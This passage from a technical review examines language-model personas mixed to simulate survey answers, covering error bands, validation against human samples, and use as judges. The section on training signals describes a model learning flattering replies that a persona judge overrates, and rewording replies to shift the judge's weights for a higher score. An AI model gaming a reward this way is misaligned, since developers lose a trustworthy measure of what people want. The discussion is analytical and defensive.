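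On the same test, Wang and colleagues' mixtures can be compared with a model that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on 8,427 sets of answers from 46 countries. Wang and colleagues used only 172 to 185 sets from the place they were predicting. Their mixtures scored 0.71 to 0.75 and the fine-tuned model 0.78, on a scale where 1 means the predicted and real distributions are identical. But the mixtures identified the most popular answer on 49% to 63% of questions, compared with 43% for the fine-tuned model.

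That is a respectable result for so little data, but the fine-tuned model's scores cover 46 countries, while the mixtures' scores cover three. Two of those three are English-speaking countries whose opinions language models tend to predict well. Wang and colleagues conclude only that some of the structure in people's preferences carries over between topics.

### From one questionnaire to another

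Lee and Wang tested how well personas reproduce the relations between people's answers on different subjects. They used 15 psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and attitudes to the environment, all completed by the 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500. For each pair of questionnaires, they built personas from 40 people's exact answers to one and had the personas complete the other. They then compared the correlation between the two questionnaires among personas with the correlation among people.

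Across 139 pairs of questionnaires, the simulated correlations tracked the human ones fairly well. Agreement was 0.70 for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B, where 1 would be perfect. It was higher for moderately related questionnaires (0.78 to 0.81) than for more distant ones (0.59 to 0.66). This is consistent with the poorer results on new topics, although Lee and Wang measured correlations between questionnaires and Wang and colleagues measured totals.

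The models got the direction of the correlation right for 83% to 87% of pairs, but the simulated correlations were off by an average of 0.19 to 0.32. Lee and Wang did not compare the models with a simpler method, but their figures suggest that one could have done as well or better. The human correlations between the more distant questionnaires had a standard deviation of 0.146. Guessing their average for every pair would therefore have missed by less than 0.15 on average, while the models missed by 0.19 to 0.30. Part of the models' error is chance, because 40 personas are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

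Some simulated relations were also inconsistent. Among people, the correlation between empathy and conscientiousness is the same whichever questionnaire comes first. With Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.63 when the researchers built personas from empathy answers and measured conscientiousness, and −0.41 when they did the reverse.

A newer model may not do better. On a smaller set of 14 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B had lower agreement with people, a larger average error and more results in the wrong direction than either Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Fourteen pairs are too few for a firm ranking, but a mixture that passed its tests with one model should be retested when the model changes.

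### Personas made from other data

A researcher who has no answers from the target survey could build personas from other data. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) used film reviews, shopping histories and other surveys in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, wrote the personas and then estimated the answer percentages for each one. Lee and colleagues averaged the estimates from 30 personas per demographic group, without fitted weights, and compared the averages with the results of five surveys.

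The comparison prompt gave the model one fact about the group, such as "You are Male". On three of the five surveys, it beat every set of personas, partly because the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly from their reviews or answers and so put personas in the wrong groups. When Lee and colleagues assigned the personas using the real demographics of people from other surveys, the error fell in all 12 comparisons. The personas then beat the one-fact prompt in six of them, up from one.

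Personas made from the target survey itself did better. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from between 20% and 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey and tested them on the rest. When the personas included the respondents' real demographics and drew on at least 40% of the questions, they beat the one-fact prompt. This is probably because more of the test questions then had related questions in the persona's history, so the result may not extend to new topics.

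Three repetitions at 80% show how much the choice of test questions matters. The error, measured as the share of people who would have to change their answer, was as follows:

| | One-fact prompt | Personas from the same survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0.131 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Second split | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.008 |
| Third split | 0.169 | 0.153 | 0.016 |

The personas scored better than the prompt on each split, but the prompt scored better on the first split than the personas did on the second. If the researchers had tested the two methods on different questions, they could easily have ranked the prompt above the personas.

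### Changes over time

Opinion can change even when the question stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested this with American answers from waves 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey. They wanted to estimate how people in wave 6 would have answered questions that only wave 7 asked. To check the estimates, they hid some of the wave 6 answers to 125 questions that both waves had asked.

They tried two ways of using the personas. One was to fit an ordinary mixture to the wave 6 answers that remained. The other was to start from the wave 7 answers and use the personas only to predict the change:

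$$\hat r^{(6)}_{ik}=r^{(7)}_{ik}+\sum_j w_j\,d_{j,ik}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_j w_j=0$$

Here $r^{(7)}_{ik}$ is the share choosing option $k$ on question $i$ in wave 7. The weights add to zero, so some must be negative. For example, a weight of 0.05 on a religious persona and −0.05 on a secular one moves five points of support from the secular persona's answer to the religious persona's wherever the two differ.

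With 72 known questions, the results were:

| Prediction of wave 6 | Squared error, new questions | Typical miss | Squared error, hidden questions | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 7 answers, unchanged | 0.0036 | 6.0 points | 0.0030 | 5.5 points |
| Mixture fitted to wave 6 | 0.0097–0.0110 | 9.8–10.5 points | 0.0142–0.0153 | 11.9–12.4 points |
| Wave 7 answers plus the predicted change | 0.0032 | 5.7 points | 0.0023 | 4.8 points |

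The 16 new questions were not used to build the personas or fit the weights. The 18 hidden questions had influenced which personas were in the pool, but the weights were fitted without the wave 6 answers to those questions.

The ordinary mixture's squared error was about three times as high as that from reusing the other wave's answers on new questions, and five times as high on hidden ones. Predicting the change from those answers reduced squared error by 12.1% on new questions and 23.3% on hidden ones, compared with reusing them unchanged. On new questions, this reduced the typical miss by less than half a point. Predicting the change still helped slightly with only five known questions.

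Wang and colleagues did not try correcting the wave 7 answers without using personas, for instance by moving every distribution slightly towards an even split. It is therefore unclear how much of the small gain depends on the personas' answers.

The fitted weights seem to last reasonably well. For ten demographic groups, weights fitted to wave 7 predicted 16 questions from wave 6 with a squared error of 0.0129, compared with 0.0127 for weights fitted to wave 6. But weights fitted to the population as a whole did just as well for these groups, with an error of 0.0123, so the test may have been too coarse to detect outdated weights.

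### What a mixture has to beat

If an earlier poll asked the same question, a mixture has to predict the new result more accurately than the earlier result does. The earlier result already reflects the effects of the question's wording and of people's stable opinions, which a mixture has to reconstruct from its personas. The earlier result is likely to be hardest to beat on questions where opinion changes slowly.

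A question that nobody has asked before has no earlier answer, but a mixture should still beat one constant distribution. On one measure of film ratings, such a distribution accounted for nearly all of the improvement that Fan and colleagues' mixture made.

Mixtures should also be compared with a well-chosen plain prompt. Outperforming a prompt that tells the model to answer as an average American proves little, because the replies barely vary. A prompt that asks directly for the percentage of people choosing each option is a harder test. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were about as accurate as a survey of 23 people, which implies a typical error of 9 or 10 percentage points per option on a fairly divided question. Wang and colleagues' mixtures were off by 12 points on average, but that study used an older model and different questions.

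A mixture can also start from one of these rivals instead of competing with it. Wang and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a general version of their method for predicting change:

$$\hat r_{ik}=\Big(1-\sum_j w_j\Big)a_{ik}+\sum_j w_j\,d_{j,ik}$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the starting prediction, such as last year's answer. If every persona has a weight of zero, the result is simply that starting prediction. The L1 penalty would then do what it does in an ordinary lasso and remove personas that don't improve the prediction enough, which it can't do properly while the weights have to add up to one.

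## How uncertain a mixture's answer is, and when human answers are needed

Suppose a mixture predicts that 58% of a population supports a new policy. Before reporting a majority, a researcher needs to know how far off that figure could be. In an opinion poll, the margin of error depends mainly on how many people the pollster interviews. Applying the same formula to 1,000 personas would give a margin that is far too small.

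### More personas, same bias

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a population in which 40% would say yes and a model whose simulated respondents say yes 60% of the time. If a researcher averages $k$ simulated answers, the expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{(0.6-0.4)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{k}}_{\text{simulation noise}}$$

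Increasing the number of simulated answers from 25 to 10,000 reduces the typical noise from about 10 points to half a point, but the bias stays at 20 points. With 10,000 answers, a pollster's formula would give 60%, plus or minus one point. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the interval excludes the true 40% once there are about 18 simulated answers. Writing new personas doesn't help much either, because one model plays them all and they share its errors.

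Their solution is to limit the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the bias. The interval is

$$\bar y_k \pm z\, s_k\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}$$

where $\bar y_k$ is the average of the simulated answers, $s_k$ is their standard deviation and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The factor $C$, which is greater than one, widens the interval. Without it, an interval centred on the wrong value would contain the truth less than 95% of the time for any $k$. The researcher chooses $k$ as follows:

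1. Collect questions that resemble the target question and have known human answers, and have the model answer each of them many times.
2. For each possible $k$, compute the interval from the first $k$ simulated answers to each question.
3. Count how often the human average falls outside the interval.
4. Choose the largest $k$ for which this happens on no more than 2.5% of questions, both at that $k$ and at every smaller one.

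The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages come from samples. When an interval misses the true value, about half the time the sample average is even farther from the interval than the true value is, so the researcher is certain to see the miss. The true miss rate is therefore at most about twice the observed rate.

The chosen $k$, divided by $C$, also estimates how many randomly sampled people would be as informative as the model. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre where a fixed number of real people, drawn at random from the population, answer every query. Someone who called 10,000 times would learn exactly what those people think, but would learn no more about the rest of the population than a sample of that size can show.

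The tests covered eight models, all now old. On 385 opinion questions from OpinionQA, GPT-4o did best, and its answers were about as informative as a random sample of 58 people. A sample of that size would usually come within 13 percentage points of the true figure on an evenly split yes-or-no question. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was only as informative as a random sample of around 20 pupils or fewer.

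These counts differ from those of Bang and colleagues, who found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents. Bang and colleagues use the average squared error, while Huang and colleagues' count depends on the errors near the top of the range, since the interval has to work on 95% of questions. The two groups also tested different models on different questions, so the figures don't show that GPT-4o is better.

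The method's mathematical guarantee is weaker than 95% coverage. With $m$ calibration questions, the interval's coverage can fall short of its target by up to about $\sqrt{2/m}$. Each opinion test used 231 calibration questions, so the shortfall could be as large as about nine percentage points. In practice, coverage on the remaining questions was close to the target or better.

A researcher can apply the same procedure to a persona mixture with non-negative weights by drawing $k$ personas in proportion to their weights. The calibration questions must be different from those used to fit the weights.

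### Placebo tests on questions and populations

In the placebo test for Proposition 99, California's error ratio was the largest of 39, which gives a p-value of 1/39. A persona mixture usually has no event whose effect needs testing, so the rank is of little use there. But the practice of measuring the method's errors where the truth is known still applies.

A researcher can do this by predicting answers to other questions for the same population, or to the same question for other populations. *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2017) gives reasons to prefer the first, which is like comparing California with its own past. Comparing it with other states requires a model that works for all of those states. The p-value of 1/39 also has its usual meaning only if chance determined which state passed the law,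 but states don't adopt tobacco laws at random.

For personas, though, testing a mixture on another population can reveal an error specific to the target question, which tests on other questions would miss. Suppose a researcher wants to know what British people think about a question that pollsters have asked only Americans. The researcher can fit a mixture to American answers on the reference questions and check how well it predicts the American answer to the target question. A large error could mean that the question's wording makes the personas agree too readily. A small error is reassuring only if the model handles the question similarly for both countries.

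### Bands from held-out questions

Chernozhukov and colleagues turn past errors into a confidence interval using conformal inference. Suppose we guess that Proposition 99 reduced California's cigarette sales by 20 packs per person in 1989. If the guess is right, adding 20 packs to the actual figure gives what sales would have been without the law. We then refit the synthetic control on all 20 years from 1970 to 1989. If 1989 has the largest error of the 20, we reject the guess, since a correct guess would produce this result only one time in 20. The guesses we don't reject form a 95% confidence interval.

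The guarantee is exact if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds even if the synthetic control is poor, but the interval will then be wide.

In simulations with 19 earlier years and 50 donors, fitting the weights without the later year caused overfitting, which badly distorted the error rates. A mixture with 300 personas and 57 reference questions has the same problem. To apply the full method, a researcher would try answers to the target question, such as 50%, 51% and 52%, and refit the weights each time as if that answer were known.

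A simpler method is to fit the weights once and measure the errors on held-out questions. With 99 held-out questions, the researcher sorts the absolute errors and takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 22 points and the mixture predicts 58%, the 95% band runs from 36% to 80%. Including the target question's error makes 100 errors. If the target question is exchangeable with the held-out questions, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95% chance that it is among the 95 smallest.

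A 95% band needs at least 19 held-out questions. With exactly 19, its half-width is the largest error on those questions. Wang and colleagues held out 15% of each survey, which is about ten questions for their shortest one. With ten questions, even using the largest error as the half-width gives only 91% coverage.

Their results also roughly indicate how wide such bands would be. The typical miss was 12 points per answer option, so if the errors followed a bell curve, a 95% band would extend about 24 points either side of the prediction. For the 58% in favour of the policy, the band would run from 34% to 82%, which is too wide to establish a majority.

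The exchangeability assumption is often hard to defend. Researchers usually simulate answers to a question because nobody has asked it, and new questions may differ from old ones in ways that make them harder to predict. For instance, pollsters tend to ask about familiar issues, while a firm may want to know about a product that doesn't exist yet.

If the target question belongs to a new topic, 99 held-out questions from 12 topics don't provide 99 independent comparisons, because errors within a topic are related. The researcher could instead leave out each topic in turn, fit the weights on the rest, and measure the error on one question drawn at random from the omitted topic, but the resulting 12 errors allow at most 92% coverage.

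Even when the assumption holds, the 95% coverage is an average over questions. The band could contain the true answer for nearly all questions about schools but for only 80% of those about immigration.

### Error curves

A single band also doesn't show how a simulator's errors are distributed. Two simulators could have the same average error even though one is slightly wrong on every question and the other is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) therefore estimates the whole quantile curve of a simulator's errors, which shows the error that 50%, 80% or 95% of questions stay below.

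The difficulty is that the human answers also come from samples. For each question, Lin and colleagues calculate a range that probably contains the true human value, then record the largest error consistent with that range. They sort these worst-case errors and read the curve at a slightly higher point than the one they want, because some ranges will miss the truth. If the ranges have an average coverage of $\bar\gamma$, then to find the error that a share $\tau$ of questions stay below, they read the curve at

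$$\bar\gamma\,\tau+(1-\bar\gamma)$$

The 90% point comes from the 91st percentile of the worst-case errors when $\bar\gamma$ is 0.87, as in their main test, and would come from the 95th if $\bar\gamma$ were 0.5.

Each question needs more than one human answer. If a researcher has one answer to each of 100 questions, and half of them are yes, the researcher can't tell from these data whether people are evenly divided on every question or all agree on each one, with yes the unanimous answer to half of them.

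The main test used 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with up to 500 human answers and 200 simulated answers to each. GPT-4o had the most consistently low errors, followed closely by GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B had much larger errors on their worst questions. All four beat random answering on over 80% of questions but lost that advantage on the hardest ones.

Lin and colleagues also tried a method with no simulated respondents. It predicted the answers to each question from human answers to questions with a similar meaning, and did well over most of the curve. Persona mixtures should have to beat this method too, since the researcher already has the human answers it needs.

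With 50 human answers per question, the estimated curve was far above the true one, while with 500 or more it was reasonably close. The published curves use a formula that is exact only for an unlimited number of questions. With 235 questions, the strict guarantee requires reading the curve at a higher point, and the guaranteed coverage is still about 10 percentage points lower. The method also applies to only one question at a time, so it can't show whether a simulator gets the relations between answers right.

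### Allowing for the wrong weights

The width of a conformal band comes from errors on other questions, so it doesn't show how much the target prediction depends on the particular fitted weights. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik, 2021) addresses this by splitting the uncertainty into two parts. One part covers how far the fitted weights could be from the best ones, and the other covers the random error in the later period, which would remain even with the best weights.

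Suppose that weights within the first allowance give predictions from 52% to 62%, and that even the best weights could miss a new question by up to 15 points. The mixture's interval then runs from 37% to 77%. If each allowance is too small at most 2.5% of the time, the interval contains the truth at least 95% of the time.

Ferguson and Ross show why the first allowance is necessary. They pretended that Virginia had passed California's tobacco law and built a synthetic Virginia from a blend of states. It matched Virginia's sales well before 1989 but predicted sales in 2000 poorly. Another blend fit the earlier years only slightly worse and matched sales in 2000 exactly, so the earlier years could not have shown which blend would predict better.

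They use such cases to measure how sensitive a result is. For each donor state, they calculate how much the weights would have to change, or how much worse they would have to fit, to predict the state's later outcome exactly. They then assume that California's weights are wrong by no more than that, and work out which effects the law could have had. They also find the smallest error at which the law might have had no effect, and count how many donors had errors at least that large. This method broadly confirmed the conclusions of several well-known studies.

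A researcher can do the same with personas by finding the highest and lowest predictions among all weights that fit nearly as well as the best ones. For personas A, B and C, the predictions ranged from 50% to 70% without any loss of fit. The researcher can use held-out questions to decide how much loss of fit to allow. On some of these questions, no weighting will reach the human answer, because every persona makes the same mistake. Ferguson and Ross had the same problem with the states with the highest and lowest sales in 2000, and treated those states' errors as infinite. If many held-out questions have this problem, no range of weights can express the real uncertainty.

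*Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* proposes fitting the weights on an early set of years and using a later set, still before the event, to measure the gap between the target and its synthetic control. The interval then has the form

$$\hat\theta \pm (B+t\,\hat\sigma)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated effect, $t\,\hat\sigma$ allows for random noise, and $B$ is the largest bias the economist is willing to assume. In simulations, the usual approach of fitting weights and estimating noise on the same years produced 95% intervals that contained the truth only 82% of the time.

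The paper's preferred version limits how sharply the gap between the two can bend after the event. The paper calculates how much bending would overturn the conclusion and compares that with the bending seen in placebo tests. The estimated cost of German reunification holds up under more bending than any placebo shows, although the margin shrinks if 1990 is left out of the later set. The Basque result holds up under the amount seen in most placebos. California's result holds up only if the gap bends less than it does in most placebos, so the method's best-known example is less secure than a reader might infer from its p-value of 1/39.

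A researcher can ask how large an error would overturn a conclusion, even though survey questions have no order and the gap between a mixture and a population therefore has no trend that could change over time. Suppose the mixture predicts 58% support. If that is eight points too high, there is no majority. If errors are normally distributed with a typical size of 12 points, mixtures would overestimate by at least eight points on about one question in four, so the finding of a majority is weak. If the prediction were 85%, it would have to be 35 points too high, and the same errors would leave little doubt about the majority.

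### The case for asking people

All of these methods estimate the error on the target question from errors elsewhere. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that such estimates are not enough for research meant to confirm a hypothesis. Researchers often show that simulated answers resemble human ones in one setting and then rely on them in another, which the paper calls heuristic validation.

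Their first objection is that the model may have been trained on the test material. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

The second objection applies even to a model that has seen nothing. Small errors can badly distort a result if they are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give an average of $10 to a charity, while simulated Democrats give $11 and simulated Republicans $9. The simulated average is correct in a sample with equal numbers of each, but the simulation shows a $2 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. A regression using those labels was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only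 about 40% of the time.

To rule this out, a researcher needs human answers to show that the model's errors are unrelated to everything in the analysis. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who already knew this would not need the simulation.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion from econometrics. They treat a language model as a measuring instrument with unknown errors, and recommend collecting a small validation sample for which the researcher also has the correct measurements. They found that without one, changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size, statistical significance and even the direction of an estimated relationship.

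They tested the remedy on the topics of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had a model label them all, and used the human labels for only 250. Most regressions that relied on the model's labels were substantially biased. Using the 250 human labels to correct the errors removed the bias for all four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 bills alone.

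Labelling a bill is easier than predicting a stranger's opinion, so the gain in precision may not carry over to personas. The argument for a validation sample still applies. Ludwig and colleagues apply it to simulated respondents, which they say can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

### Combining people and personas

Prediction-powered inference is a way of doing this. The researcher asks the target question of $n$ people and also simulates each of them. The researcher then simulates $N$ more people from the same population, usually a much larger number. If $Y_i$ is person $i$'s real answer, $f(X_i)$ is the simulated answer and $\tilde X_i$ describes one of the additional people, the estimate is

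$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(X_i)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(\tilde X_i)\right)$$

The first average is the ordinary poll result. The term in brackets shows whether the people polled happen to be unusual, judging by their digital twins, and $\lambda$ sets how much to correct for this.

Suppose 55 of 100 people say yes, while 60 of their twins do. Among 10,000 other twins, 64% say yes. This four-point gap between the two groups of twins suggests that the poll reached slightly too few supporters. The estimate rises by the full four points, to 59%, if $\lambda$ is 1, and by 1.2 points, to 56.2%, if $\lambda$ is 0.3.

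The twins' general bias doesn't matter. If they all said yes 20 points too often, both averages in the bracket would be 20 points too high and the difference would stay the same. What matters is how well the twins predict which people say yes. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the poll is as precise as one with

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{N+n}}$$

people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The table shows what 100 interviews would be worth with an unlimited number of additional twins whose answers vary as much as people's:

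| Correlation between twins and people | With the best $\lambda$ | With $\lambda$ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

Poor twins therefore barely reduce the number of interviews needed, but they do little harm if the researcher chooses $\lambda$ from the data. Trusting them fully can give a worse result than ignoring them. Fan and colleagues' twins of American survey participants had correlations of at most 0.3 after calibration, so adding them to 100 interviews would be equivalent to conducting at most about 110.

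Real applications have produced similar gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. Krsteski and colleagues started with 100 human answers from two large surveys and gained up to 14%. Better models could increase these gains, but people don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect model of a person could not reach a correlation of 1 with that person's answers.

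The method also needs a good human sample. If the 100 people are students and the target population is all adults, the correction will be wrong unless the researcher reweights the sample. If the sample is very small, the estimate of the model's bias is unreliable. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have interviewed enough people to estimate that bias would be just as satisfied with the interviews alone. A gain of 10% may not justify the extra work in an ordinary survey, but it could in an expensive medical study.

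A persona mixture fitted only to published totals can't be used this way, because it has no twin for each person in the poll. A researcher can instead average the mixture's prediction with the poll result, weighting each by the number of people it is worth. If a poll of 100 people gives 55% and a mixture worth 23 people predicts 65%, the average is 57%, which is typically about as accurate as a poll of 123 people. Adding the equivalent of 23 respondents helps a pilot study of 20 people a lot but barely improves a poll of 1,000. Unlike prediction-powered inference, this approach doesn't protect against a mixture that is badly wrong on the target question.

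### When nobody can answer

Some researchers use simulations because they can't collect human answers to the target question, so requiring those answers would rule out their studies. Hullman and colleagues report Kozlowski and Evans's view that a model that matches people in one setting may be good enough to study another where human data are out of reach. Examples include past attitudes, members of small or elite groups, and questionnaires too long for anyone to finish.

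Synthetic control offers some support for this view. Nobody can observe California in 1995 without Proposition 99, yet economists accept estimates of what would have happened there. They judge these estimates by how closely the weighted average of other states matched California before the law, by placebo tests, and by the reasons for thinking that California and those states respond to the same influences. A rule that only direct observation can support a claim would rule out the method.

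However, economists average the behaviour of real smokers in real states. A persona mixture also needs the model's answers to depend on people's traits roughly as human answers do, and a researcher can't check this assumption without human answers. The comparison with synthetic control therefore supports using mixtures where the researcher can test them on similar questions and populations, with an interval that reflects the errors found there. It gives much less support to simulating a group that no survey has reached.

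Another reply is that a simulation can help decide which questions to put to people, even if it isn't evidence itself. Hullman and colleagues see some value in this but warn that models find effects too easily. They cite Cui and colleagues, who compared simulations with 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas work and a model has both rates. It would select about 83 ideas, of which eight work, which is no better than choosing at random.

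The size of a simulated effect may be more informative than its statistical significance. In two large comparisons, the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was roughly 0.5 in one and 0.85 in the other, although the simulated effects were too large on average. In a smaller test by Manning and colleagues, simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. A researcher could use simulations to find ideas with large effects, but would probably overlook or misjudge many small ones.

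Often, people could answer the questions, but there are too many to ask them all. Hullman and colleagues describe a design by Manning and Horton that suits this case. The researcher lists every scenario of interest in advance and collects human answers to a random selection. Because the selection is random, the model's accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios.

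The same design would make the conformal band valid. A firm with 500 possible product changes could ask customers about 99 of them, chosen at random, and use a mixture to predict the reaction to the other 401. The mixture's errors on the 99 would give a 95% band for a change picked at random from the 401. The 95% guarantee would not cover the change the mixture ranks highest, because a change can rank highest partly through an error in its favour, so the firm would still need to ask customers about that one.

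## Persona mixtures as training signals and judges

Launching the product change that a mixture ranks highest favours changes the mixture overrates. Training an AI system on a mixture's scores creates the same problem on a much larger scale. A pollster writes questions without knowing how the mixture will answer them, but a developer has a model write thousands of replies, has the personas rate them, and adjusts the model to write more of whatever scored well. This pushes the model towards replies that the personas rate too generously, which may look nothing like the reference questions used to set the weights.

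### Searching for the highest score

Suppose a developer fits two personas to human ratings of three ordinary chatbot replies, then uses the mixture to rate a fourth that compliments the user in every sentence. The figures are the shares who approve:

| Reply | People | Persona A | Persona B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compliments | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| One compliment | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
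| Two compliments | 65% | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Compliments in every sentence | 20% | 95% | 55% | 75% |

Equal weights fit the first three replies exactly, and no other weights do. The fourth reply gets the mixture's highest score, although 80% of people would reject it. Reweighting can't fix this, because both personas approve of the reply more often than people do.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. If one reply in 1,000 is of the fourth kind, full of compliments, and the mixture scores the rest exactly right, the mixture's average error is about 0.06 points. A developer who samples 16 replies and keeps the top-scoring one has a 1.6% chance of choosing a reply of this kind. With 1,000 samples, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to produce more high-scoring outputs, can make such replies the model's usual output.

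The developer can collect human ratings of the new replies as training proceeds and refit the weights. Once the fourth reply is among the reference questions, the smallest possible miss on it is 35 points, with all the weight on persona B. The developer can then see that the pool needs different personas.

Even without such extreme replies, a judge that is fairly accurate overall can be bad at choosing the best reply to a prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a 2025 version of GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking its top-scored reply each time captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among replies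 to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. If true quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, the share of the possible improvement captured equals the within-prompt correlation, so one would expect about 27%, close to the 21% observed.

GPT-5 also gave tied scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg asked it to compare two replies directly, the share captured rose from 21% to 61%, though some of those pairs included a deliberately bad reply. This judge was a single model without personas, but a mixture fitted to ratings of unrelated texts could have the same weakness. Reference questions for a judge should therefore ask people to choose between replies to the same request.

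### Weights that depend on the context

The mixture in the example uses the same weights for every request. In Mixture of Personas, the method developed by Bui and colleagues, the weights depend on the context, such as the title of the film under review. A sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, processes the context and each persona's description. Learned matrices convert the results into vectors $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf g_k$, and persona $k$ receives the weight

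$$\pi_k(x)=\frac{e^{\mathbf x\cdot\mathbf g_k}}{\sum_l e^{\mathbf x\cdot\mathbf g_l}}$$

A second set of weights, $\Omega_{kj}(x)$, gives the chance of showing persona $k$ the real text $j$ as an example. The probability of a response $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\sum_j \Omega_{kj}(x)\;p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid \text{persona }k,\ \text{example }j,\ x)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's own probability. Training makes a set of real texts as probable as possible by adjusting the matrices, while the language model stays the same. To keep a text from helping to predict itself, the method hides it from the examples while computing its probability.

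Bui and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with 1,000 example texts and 100 personas that a language model wrote by summarising clusters of real texts. They judged the mixture by the data it generated. On a measure of distance between generated and real texts, it scored 0.951 for news articles, compared with 1.980 for the best rival method. They also trained classifiers on 5,000 generated texts and tested them on real ones. A score of 1 is perfect:

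| Classifier trained on | News topics | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 0.903 | 0.896 | 0.919 | 0.877 |
| Texts from the mixture | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.845 | 0.865 |
| Texts from the best rival | 0.836 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.821 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples of real writing. Without them, the distance for news articles rose from 0.951 to 3.694, slightly worse than the 3.535 from a plain prompt with no personas. Replacing the personas with 100 that GPT-4 had written without seeing the data raised the distance only to 1.674. These tests measure whether the mixture writes like a population, which is a different skill from rating texts as the population would.

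Weights that vary with the context weaken the analogy with synthetic control. Synthetic California's long match with the real state is persuasive because the blend is the same every year. If the economist could use mostly Utah in one year and mostly Nevada in the next, a long match would be much easier to get and would be weaker evidence about California's hidden traits. The weights for a new context also come from the learned matrices, which may have been trained on nothing like it.

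Varying the weights makes sense when the population varies. Bui and colleagues point out that critics may write a larger share of the reviews for an art-house film than for an action film. But if the target is always the adult population of one country, its make-up doesn't change with the question. If the weights still change, they may be compensating for personas that answer some questions wrongly.

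A judge with context-dependent weights could also let a model in training raise its score by shifting those weights. Suppose a lenient persona approves of a reply 90% of the time and a strict one 30%. With equal weights, the reply scores 60%. If the weights depend on the reply's wording, a rewrite that shifts them to 80% and 20% raises the score to 78%, even if both approval rates stay the same. Letting the weights depend only on the user's request would prevent this.

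### Synthetic users and reward ensembles

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes a testbed for pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. Wang and colleagues drew their census-based pool from its 1,586 personas. Each persona gave feedback on 200 pairs of replies, for a total of 317,200 pairs across 3,868 prompts. Developers can use the testbed to check whether a model adapts to different users, and they can repeat the test exactly, which is difficult with human volunteers.

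Human judges checked how well the models played the personas. Their checks can show that a reply suits a persona's description, but not that 30% of Americans would choose a reply because 30% of the personas did. To test that, a developer needs to know how real people choose between the same pairs of replies.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from how people divide and do without personas. Developers usually train a chatbot with one reward function, a model that gives each reply a score. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a single function can only rank one above the other, and the 30% disappear. An ensemble contains several reward functions with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one. It is pairwise calibrated if, for every request $x$ and pair of replies $y_1$ and $y_2$,

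$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]=p^*(x,y_1,y_2)$$

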